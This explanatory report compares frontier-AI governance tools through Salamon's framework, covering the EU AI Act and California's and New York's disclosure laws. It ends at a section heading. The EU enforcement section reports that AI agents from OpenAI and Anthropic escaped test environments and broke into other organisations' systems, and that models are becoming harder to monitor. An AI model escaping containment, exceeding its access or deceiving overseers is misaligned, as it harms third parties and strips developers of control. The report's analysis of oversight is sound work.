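# Comparing governance instruments for frontier AI: mandates, procurement, disclosure and subsidies

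## How Salamon's four dimensions compare policy tools

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level rises as models improve, so each law that regulates frontier developers, the companies that train these models, has to set its own threshold. A government can influence these companies through several roles. As a lawmaker, it can order them to take precautions or to publish what they know about their models' risks. As a customer, it can decide which models its agencies buy and on what terms. It can also pay for work it wants done through research funding, access to its computers or tax breaks. Comparing these approaches requires common terms because they differ in who bears the cost, who does the work and how much freedom the developer keeps to do something else.

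*The New Governance and the Tools of Public Action* (Salamon, 2001) compares policy tools by four properties: coerciveness (how far a tool restricts behaviour), directness (how far the government does the work itself), automaticity (how far the tool relies on existing administrative structures) and visibility (how far its costs show up in the budget). Lester Salamon, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, adapted the article from the introduction to a handbook he edited, *The Tools of Government*. His examples come mostly from American housing, health care, welfare and pollution control, and none concerns AI.

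Salamon argued against picturing government as a set of agencies whose employees deliver services. By his count, direct provision of goods and services made up 5.2% of the United States federal government's activity by value in fiscal year 1999. Adding income support, interest and direct loans brought the share to 28.1%. The rest ran through contractors, grant recipients, private banks, regulated firms and the tax system. His total combines cash spent, loans guaranteed and taxes forgone, so the exact percentages mean little, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by how he added them up. If outsiders carry out most public programmes, the arrangement that brings them in deserves at least as much study as the agency nominally in charge.

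### What counts as a tool

Salamon defined a tool of public action as "an identifiable method through which collective action is structured to address a public problem". By "identifiable" he meant that all instances of a tool share certain defining features, while other features vary with the design. Every grant, for example, involves a payment from a government to another government or a private body, but a grant programme may specify the permitted uses in detail or leave them almost open. A tool "structures" action by fixing who takes part, in what role and on what terms, for longer than a single transaction. The action is "collective" because people outside government do much of it.

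A programme applies a tool to a particular field, and a policy is a collection of programmes with a common field or aim. American federal housing policy came to about $333 billion in 1999. One programme within it, worth about $21 billion, used vouchers to help tenants rent from private landlords. Salamon also counted the payments that Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, makes to hospitals as a kind of voucher. His central premise is that a tool creates similar pressures, and places similar demands on administrators, wherever a government applies it. Drawing lessons for AI from housing or clean air depends on that premise, which he stated more than he demonstrated.

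Each tool is in turn a bundle of four elements:

- a good or activity, such as a payment, a prohibition or a piece of information;
- a delivery vehicle, such as a loan, a rule or the tax code;
- a delivery system, meaning the organisations that do the delivering;
- a set of rules, formal or informal, about how those organisations deal with one another.

A direct loan and a loan guarantee both get cash to a borrower through a loan. A public agency makes a direct loan itself. Under a guarantee, a commercial bank lends the money, and the rules state when the government will reimburse the bank if the borrower fails to repay. Bank lending officers then make the day-to-day decisions using their own idea of a good risk, so Salamon expected a guarantee programme to look markedly different from government lending.

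Many programmes combine several tools, and politicians sometimes mislabel the tools. President Roosevelt insisted on a symbolic employee contribution to Social Security so that he could sell the scheme as insurance, though it lacked most of the features that define insurance. A law's name is therefore poor evidence of which tool it uses, and anyone placing a law on Salamon's scales has to work out the four elements first.

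Salamon separated external tools, which a government uses to affect society, from internal tools, which it uses to run its own affairs, and his article deals with the external ones. He classed the purchase of the government's own supplies as internal. A department that buys AI software for its own staff, and attaches conditions meant to change how the supplier treats everyone else, combines the two, so his entries for contracting fit this case only loosely.

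### Five criteria for judging results

Salamon chose five results as his criteria before he chose his dimensions. Policy tools differ in many ways, and he reasoned that a difference should count as a dimension only if some theory connects it to a result that people care about.

Effectiveness is the extent to which an activity achieves its objectives, normally leaving cost aside. It is hard to measure because legislators who disagree about a programme's purpose often leave it vague, and the people who run the programme then settle it in practice. Efficiency weighs results against costs. Salamon asked for a "double balance sheet" that counts the government's costs on one side and the rest of society's on the other. A safety rule that costs the treasury almost nothing can cost an industry billions.

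Equity can mean fairness, with benefits and costs spread evenly among everyone eligible, or redistribution towards people who have less, and the two can conflict. Manageability is how easy the programme is to run, and it tends to fall as the number of separate actors rises. The last criterion combines political feasibility, which is whether a tool can win enough support to pass, with legitimacy, which is whether citizens accept the result as a proper use of public power. Salamon thought legitimacy depends on accountability and on whether people can see a connection between the taxes they pay and the services they get.

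### Coerciveness

A tool is coercive to the extent that it restricts what people may do, rather than merely encouraging or discouraging it. A regulator can order a factory that discharges waste into a river to install a particular filter, which is highly coercive. If the government instead charges the factory for each unit of waste, the factory may keep polluting as long as it pays. Salamon placed such charges at the outer edge of his medium category. A tax deduction for filters leaves the decision entirely to the owner, and he rated tax deductions low.

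Salamon expected coercive tools to be more effective and to redistribute more, because the government has clear authority to act and private actors have little leeway to depart from what the programme specifies. These tools also cost the government little, because the regulated firms bear most of the burden.

Mandates that are efficient for the government may be inefficient for society as a whole. The economist Charles Schultze argued in 1977 that regulation costs more than it needs to because it replaces market decisions with administrative ones. A factory told to install a particular filter, for example, cannot look for a cheaper way to clean the river. Salamon took this objection into account and rated the efficiency of highly coercive tools "high/low". He gave an unqualified "high" only to moderately coercive tools, such as vouchers, contracts and charges. A claim that mandates are "cost-efficient"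 should therefore specify that this means for the government.

Coercion also creates administrative work. An agency must track thousands of decisions by hundreds of firms, and Schultze described the result as a race in which companies find loopholes and regulators close them, while the rulebook grows. Coercion's political rating is again split. The American consumer and environmental movements of the 1970s insisted on binding rules, against the advice of most academic economists, because after years of fighting entrenched interests they wanted the tool that offered the most certainty. Once such a movement subsides, the agency it leaves behind faces the regulated industry more or less alone. Some agencies then settle into an accommodation with the firms they supervise, which political scientists call capture.

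### Directness

Directness is the extent to which the body that authorises, funds or starts an activity also carries it out. Salamon's example of the indirect extreme is publicly funded mental health care in Tucson, Arizona. Federal and state programmes paid for the care, but no federal or state official ever met a patient or anyone who treated one. The state had a master contract with a private non-profit, ADAPT, which in turn contracted with more than twenty local agencies that provided the care. A clinic that a government owns and staffs would be at the direct extreme.

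Most tools fall in between, and their placement depends on how much of the work third parties do, how independent they are and how much discretion they have. Grants rank below contracts on this scale because in the United States they often go to state governments, which have their own powers and can resist. Social regulation, Salamon's term for rules on matters such as health, worker safety and the environment, gets a medium rating "in the American context" because the federal government sets national standards and leaves much of the enforcement to the states. He noted that many tools work more directly in other countries. A European regulation could therefore rate differently, so applying the American rating to it requires checking who enforces what.

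Direct tools should be more effective, easier to manage and better at redistribution. The argument rests on principal-agent theory, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for it. The agent knows more than the principal about how the work is going, and the principal can close the gap only by paying for supervision. Salamon supported this with studies of American social programmes. Gordon Chase examined three human-service programmes in Massachusetts in 1979 and found that the worst difficulty was needing the cooperation of a player the manager did not control. Redistribution suffers when private providers can choose their clients, because they have reason to pick the ones who will make their results look good.

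Governments use indirect tools anyway, often for political reasons. In the 1930s, the federal government supported home mortgages by guaranteeing commercial banks' loans instead of lending the money itself, which neutralised the banks' opposition. Indirect tools also bring in expertise that agencies lack, introduce some competition and make it easier to change course, since the government has no large organisation of its own to dismantle. Salamon therefore rated the least direct tools high on efficiency and political support, and low on the other three criteria.

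### Automaticity

Automaticity, in Salamon's sense, is the extent to which a tool uses an existing structure, such as the market, the tax system or the courts, rather than a special administration of its own. Despite the everyday meaning of "automatic", the term does not refer to rules that trigger themselves.

Tort liability, the right to sue someone whose carelessness has injured you, shows how far Salamon's meaning of "automatic" can differ from the ordinary one. An injured person has to sue and a court has to decide, but Salamon rated tort liability as highly automatic because the courts already exist. A penalty that falls due the moment a firm misses a filing date is automatic in the ordinary sense, but it belongs to a tool of low automaticity in Salamon's sense if the government needs a dedicated agency to receive and check the filings. Specialists have also used the word differently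 from one another. In *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, Schneider and Ingram (1990) summarised earlier work by Salamon and others and illustrated automaticity by contrasting decisions made by formula with decisions made by judgement, which is closer to ordinary usage than to Salamon's 2001 definition.

Automatic tools should be efficient and fairly easy to manage, since an existing system supplies controls that officials would otherwise have to build. The economist Robert Levine argued in 1972 that automaticity was the most important single factor in whether public programmes succeed. Schultze applied the same idea to river pollution. He proposed charging polluters for their effluent instead of requiring them to install equipment, so that each could find the cheapest way to cut its own waste.

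Salamon was less convinced, because an existing system serves other purposes, which may distort the public objective. Governments also often step in because the existing system has failed. Demands for environmental and safety regulation, for example, grew out of disappointment with what lawsuits had achieved. He therefore rated highly automatic tools low on effectiveness and the least automatic ones high. He also doubted that automatic tools reduce administration as much as their supporters claim. The American Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 authorised a scheme in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute under a fixed total. Someone still has to set the total, measure each company's emissions and keep the permit market running. Such tools also inspire little enthusiasm among campaigners. Environmental groups hesitated over tradable permits because they feared that the permits would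 legitimise a right to pollute and that the pollution would collect in less desirable neighbourhoods.

### Visibility

Salamon's other easily misread term, visibility, means the degree to which a tool shows up in the ordinary process of reviewing policy, above all the annual budget. It does not refer to publicity or to how well outsiders can see into a company or its products. Salamon rated compulsory product labelling low on visibility, even though every shopper can see the labels, because manufacturers pay for them and the cost never appears in the government's accounts.

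Tax expenditures, subsidies a government gives by not collecting a tax, are his main example. The United States kept no official record of them until the 1970s, and lawmakers did not have to take explicit account of them in annual budget decisions until the 1990s. In 1999, only about $30 billion of the roughly $333 billion in federal housing support was spending. Nearly all the rest was loan guarantees and tax expenditures, which a budget can leave out.

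Invisible tools are easier to pass, especially when money is short, and Salamon suggested that this helps to explain the growth of regulation, loan guarantees and tax subsidies in the 1970s and 1980s. They also weaken accountability, which lowers efficiency. A tax break can pay people for what they would have done anyway, and a rule can burden an industry more than its purpose requires, without anyone having to defend the sum in an annual vote. On equity, he expected governments to redistribute through visible tools and favour special groups through less visible ones. In the United States, for example, welfare recipients get support through grants that legislators debate in public, while middle-class homeowners get theirs through the tax code.

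Visibility is the least developed of the four dimensions. Salamon did not predict how it affects effectiveness, and he rated manageability low for tools at both ends of the visibility scale and moderate for those in the middle without explaining why. He called his grouping of tools tentative. A tool's visibility rating also depends on a country's budget rules at the time. When the United States changed its accounting for loan guarantees in 1990, the guarantees became more visible even though they worked as before.

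Salamon announced five key dimensions but developed only these four. Later in the article he mentioned other possible distinctions, such as whether a tool gives cash or benefits in kind, and whether it subsidises producers or consumers, but he did not present either as the fifth dimension.

### Salamon's placements and how to read them

Five of Salamon's tools resemble instruments that governments now use or consider for frontier AI. Social regulation is closest to a mandate, and labelling requirements are closest to a duty to disclose information. Contracting corresponds to procurement rules, subject to the reservation about internal tools, and grants and tax expenditures are two forms of subsidy. Salamon placed them as follows.

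| Tool | Coerciveness | Directness | Automaticity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social regulation | high | medium | low | low |
| Contracting | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Labelling requirements | medium | medium | medium | low |
| Grants | medium | low | medium | high |
| Tax expenditures | low | medium | high | medium |

Each row of the framework gives predictions for one criterion. For effectiveness, social regulation's high coerciveness and low automaticity each predict a high rating, while its medium directness predicts a low to medium one. Tax expenditures get low ratings for both coerciveness and automaticity, and their directness does not offset these. The framework therefore ranks social regulation well above tax expenditures for achieving a specified goal, based on both coerciveness and automaticity.

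Salamon's scheme rates social regulation and labelling requirements the same on directness and visibility. For both, it predicts that outsiders will do much of the work and that most of the cost will not appear in the budget. The two tools differ in coerciveness, where regulation is rated high and labelling medium, and in automaticity, where regulation is rated low and labelling medium. Both differences imply that a duty to disclose should achieve less than a duty to act but be more efficient.

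Predictions are less clear for other rows. Grants' low directness should increase their political support, but their high visibility should reduce it, and Salamon gave no weights for combining the two. Contracting is rated medium on all four dimensions, which yields almost no sharp predictions.

Salamon described the links between dimensions and results as closer to "plausible hypotheses than proven facts", and he stated the ones about coercion on the condition that other things are equal. He supported them with economic theory and case studies of troubled programmes, mostly American ones from the 1960s and 1970s. He did not compare two tools that governments had applied to the same problem in similar conditions, which could show whether the tool made the difference. He also said that effectiveness varies with circumstances. Contracting, for instance, works well where several suppliers compete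 but disappoints where a government buys something like military aircraft from a handful of firms. The ratings are best taken as a list of things to check in each case.

### Other ways to sort tools

*Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* (Capano and Engeli, 2022) sets Salamon's scheme beside the four others that policy scholars cite most. In 1983, Christopher Hood sorted tools by the government resource they use: information (which he called nodality), legal authority, money or organisation. He also distinguished using a resource to find out about society from using it to change society. McDonnell and Elmore (1987), in *Alternative Policy Instruments*, had education reform in mind and sorted tools by strategy. Mandates set rules, inducements pay for particular actions, capacity-building pays to make future action possible, and system-changing tools shift authority from one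 body to another. Schneider and Ingram sorted tools by what might be stopping people from changing their behaviour as a policy requires. They matched authority to people who think the law does not direct or permit them to act, incentives or capacity-building to people who lack either, exhortation to people who reject the values behind the policy, and learning to cases where nobody yet knows what would help. In 1998, Evert Vedung sorted tools by force alone into regulation, economic means and information, better known as sticks, carrots and sermons. The choice of scheme affects how a tool is classified. For example, Vedung's scheme puts labelling among the sermons, whereas Salamon rated compulsory labelling as medium on coercion because firms that fail to comply may face a burden.

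A single scale is quick to apply, and researchers have already applied Vedung's to AI. In *Stimulating the Uptake of AI in Public Administrations*, van Noordt, Medaglia and Misuraca (2020) classified the measures that thirteen European national AI strategies included for getting governments' own departments to use AI. They counted nine of the seventeen types of measure as sermons, five as sticks and three as carrots, so the strategies relied heavily on training, awareness campaigns and better data. But the sticks include measures as different as a general AI law, which Estonia was considering, and changes to public procurement, for which the Dutch plans included hackathons to help small firms develop AI for government. On Salamon's scales, those two measures would differ at least in coerciveness, and probably also in automaticity and visibility.

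## The EU AI Act as a legal mandate

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Most of the law regulates particular uses of AI, but one chapter regulates general-purpose AI models themselves. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office. The Commission can fine companies that break the rules and take their models off the European market, so the chapter is a mandate in the sense of a legal duty backed by a penalty.

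### Which models face the strictest duties

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The threshold for this first tier is low. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

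Article 51 of the Act places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which benchmarks and other technical tests can establish. It also presumes such capabilities once a model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a hundred times the first-tier figure. The provider must then notify the AI Office without delay, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

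The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the amount of computation, which officials may estimate from the cost, duration or energy use of training.

Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a provider can calculate it before the model exists. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The Commission can partly compensate by designating models that fall below the threshold, and it must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

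### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties:

- test the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
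- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of relevant harms includes cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, violations of fundamental rights, and loss of human control over a model. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate such risks, but it does not define an unacceptable level of risk or require them to withhold a model at any particular test score.

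The Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which it defines by their outcome. A problem with an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses and may exclude a break-in that does no lasting damage. Reports go to officials, who must keep trade secrets and other protected information confidential, so the duty does not by itself give the public any information.

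Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers read this as putting testing beyond the Act's reach. But Article 55 names development as a source of the risks that a provider must mitigate. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), adds that the exception for purely internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models.

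The Commission's argument seems stronger for a model that the company later sells, since risks from its development are then risks of a marketed model. The case for the exemption is stronger for a model that is never released and is used only for research. The Commission has not yet taken a decision that would put either reading before a court.

### The Code of Practice

Because Article 55 is so general, the Act provides for a code of practice that spells out how to comply. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's own deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, of which only the last is specific to systemic-risk models.

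A provider that signs the safety and security chapter first writes a safety framework, which describes the severe risks it will test for and the level of risk it will accept. For each model, it must then consider at least four kinds of risk (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation), test for them, add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria. It must send the AI Office a report explaining this decision by the time it releases the model. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone qualified.

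After release, the signatory monitors the model and reports incidents. Once it learns of an incident, it has two days to file a first report for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches.

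Signing the Code has a limited legal benefit. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator starts by assuming they comply. A provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, so it has to prove that its method is good enough before it can argue that it followed the method.

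The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted. In July 2025, xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. In August 2026, the Commission announced that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

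Whether a provider signs the Code matters for external testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts. However, that requirement comes from the Code, and Article 55 does not mention external experts. To enforce it against a company that has not signed, the Commission would have to argue that state-of-the-art testing now includes them.

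### Powers and their use since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the Commission's main powers, and the table compares them with their use.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Use by early December 2026 |
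|---|---|---|
| Request for information | demand documents and answers by a deadline | several rounds since August |
| Evaluation | test a model itself or through appointed experts | none announced |
| Interim measure | keep a model off the market in urgent cases | none announced |
| Corrective measure | require mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | none announced |
| Fine | charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | none; no proceedings open |

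The two fine ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage ceiling applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under Article 91 of the Act, a request for information must state what the Commission wants and why, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets the procedure for evaluations, lets officials demand the same access the provider's employees have, including to source code and to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what they tested. Before it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must check at least the previous twelve months for contracts between the expert and any provider.

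The same regulation allows the Commission to impose an urgent ban before opening proceedings if it finds on first inspection that a provider has broken the Act and sees a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

Outsiders have few ways to trigger enforcement. Employees and contractors can report anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can lodge a complaint against its provider. The public complaints tool excludes breaches of the duties for general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explained.

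The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers. One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set, according to Mondaq, was for more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

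The focus then moved to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, including the platform Hugging Face. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". This was a warning rather than a formal step. By mid-October both companies had received requests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office had judged the documents they supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. Constantin relayed Euronews' account without independent confirmation.

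On 6 November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

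In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test the disputed exemption. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far.

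### Placing the regime on the four dimensions

Coerciveness is high. A provider cannot pay instead of complying with Article 55, as a factory can pay a pollution charge and keep polluting, because the Commission can also remove the model from the market. The regime is still less coercive than an order to install a particular filter, because it leaves the choice of tests and safeguards largely to the provider. Even a signatory of the Code sets its own limit for acceptable risk.

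The Act's directness is medium because the companies do the testing, the mitigation and the first round of incident reporting, and outside evaluators do some of the rest. Salamon's reason for a medium rating was that American states do much of the enforcement. The Commission enforces its own rules for general-purpose models, which is more direct. If it evaluated a model itself, the regime would be more direct still for that model.

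The regime rates low on automaticity in Salamon's sense, because the EU had to create an AI Office, a scientific panel, a code and a set of procedures, and it cannot yet rely on harmonised standards. The compute threshold is automatic in the everyday sense, since it applies without any official's decision, but this changes the rating little because officials still have to receive the notification and check everything that follows.

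The Act also has low visibility, because the EU budget includes the AI Office's salaries and contracts but not what providers spend on tests, security and paperwork.

### Is the mandate effective, and can the AI Office manage it?

These placements match those Salamon gave social regulation, so his framework implies that the regime will be effective but hard to manage. There is more evidence that it is hard to manage than that it is effective.

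The best evidence on the Act's effectiveness concerns disclosure. More than 30 companies had still not published a training summary when the first requests went out, a year after the duty began. The Commission had no power to fine them during that year, so the Act applied little of the coercion that the prediction is about. The legal duty alone was not enough for these companies, and the number that publish now will show how much the threat of a penalty adds.

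The Act's effect on safety is harder to judge. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems even though both companies had signed the Code and Article 55 had applied for almost a year. The duties may have prevented other incidents or led the companies to test more, but this is hard to show because both companies sell their models worldwide and there is no similar group of frontier developers outside the law's reach to compare them with. The reporting duty worked in part. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but also that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture.

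Her reason was that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, which closely fits Salamon's account of management problems. A regulator that depends on a company's reports cannot learn from them what the company has missed. Three civil society groups made a related complaint in an open letter, which Uuk summarised. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

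The AI Office has tried to make up for its limited expertise by drawing on outside experts. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some worked on research funding and industrial policy instead of supervision. It can now call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These experts help judge evidence, but the Office still needs people to obtain it and take cases through the procedural stages.

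The speed of enforcement has been mixed. The first requests went out about three weeks after the powers took effect, which is quick for a new regulator. But formal proceedings will start at least five months after the incidents became public in July, and developers can release a new model in less time than that. The argument over the research exemption, which began before the Commission had opened its first case, also resembles the race between loopholes and rules that Schultze described.

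### Objections about cost and innovation

When Meta refused to sign the Code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went far beyond the Act, created legal uncertainty and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. The same month, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years.

The Commission declined to pause the model rules, and Mistral later signed the Code. Amendments in 2026 then postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028. The EU therefore delayed the rules that affect the most companies and kept the ones aimed at a few large developers. This answers much of the objection about cost, because any company that can pay for 10²⁵ FLOP of training can probably afford to test the result. Several developers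 were also testing their models before the law required it, so only the additional testing and paperwork belong on the cost side of Salamon's double balance sheet.

The complaint about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. Virkkunen replies that the Act gives innovators legal certainty. That is true of the compute threshold, but Article 55 uses words such as "adequate" whose meaning will become clear only through decisions the Commission has not yet made. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until someone proves compliance could hurt a business more than a fine. The harm would extend to customers who built products on the model.

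The duties depend on a model's capabilities, not its maker's nationality, and the August requests also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48. But American companies develop many of the most capable models, so they will bear much of the burden. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would make the Act politically harder to enforce.

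## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as required disclosure

California and New York have each passed a law that makes frontier developers publish how they manage severe risks and tell the state about the worst incidents. Neither law sets a safety level that models must reach, so both mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought RAISE into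 line with California's law.

### Who must publish what

*California SB 53* (2025), whose enacted text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, shares most of its wording with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

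Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about that risk, how they protect the model's weights, how they use outside evaluators and how they manage risks from models used only by their own staff. They must review the framework every year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can include these summaries in the "system card" that most developers already publish with a model. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

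Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The penalty clauses in both laws cover only large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but doesn't risk the main fine.

Few companies fall under these rules, but the exact number is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models above the threshold in the research group Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch depends on what companies reveal about their training. Anthropic has no model among the three, yet it told legislators that SB 53 would govern developers like itself, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and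 Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds, considering whether anyone other than the developer can verify them.

### What the state learns in confidence

Both laws also require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement covers models that never reach the market, which the EU's disputed research exemption may leave out. But because it applies to "any assessment", developers can reduce what they have to report by doing less assessment.

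All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which the laws define narrowly. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Developers must also report the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The only incident they must report without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic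 risk.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the reporting requirements leave out. OpenAI's agents caused no known deaths or injuries there, and no known damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company could argue in good faith that they had not.

The laws differ most in deadlines, administration and protection for employees.

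| | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | none | large developers file their ownership and contacts, and renew every two years |
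| Whistleblower protection | yes | none |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York's registration rule is stricter than the rest of the law. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing, and the new office can charge it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The office may also add reporting requirements by regulation.

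The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These rules do not cover contractors, although outside testers may be among the first to see a problem. New York's original bill protected both employees and contractors, but amendments removed the protection for both.

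### Why the lighter design passed

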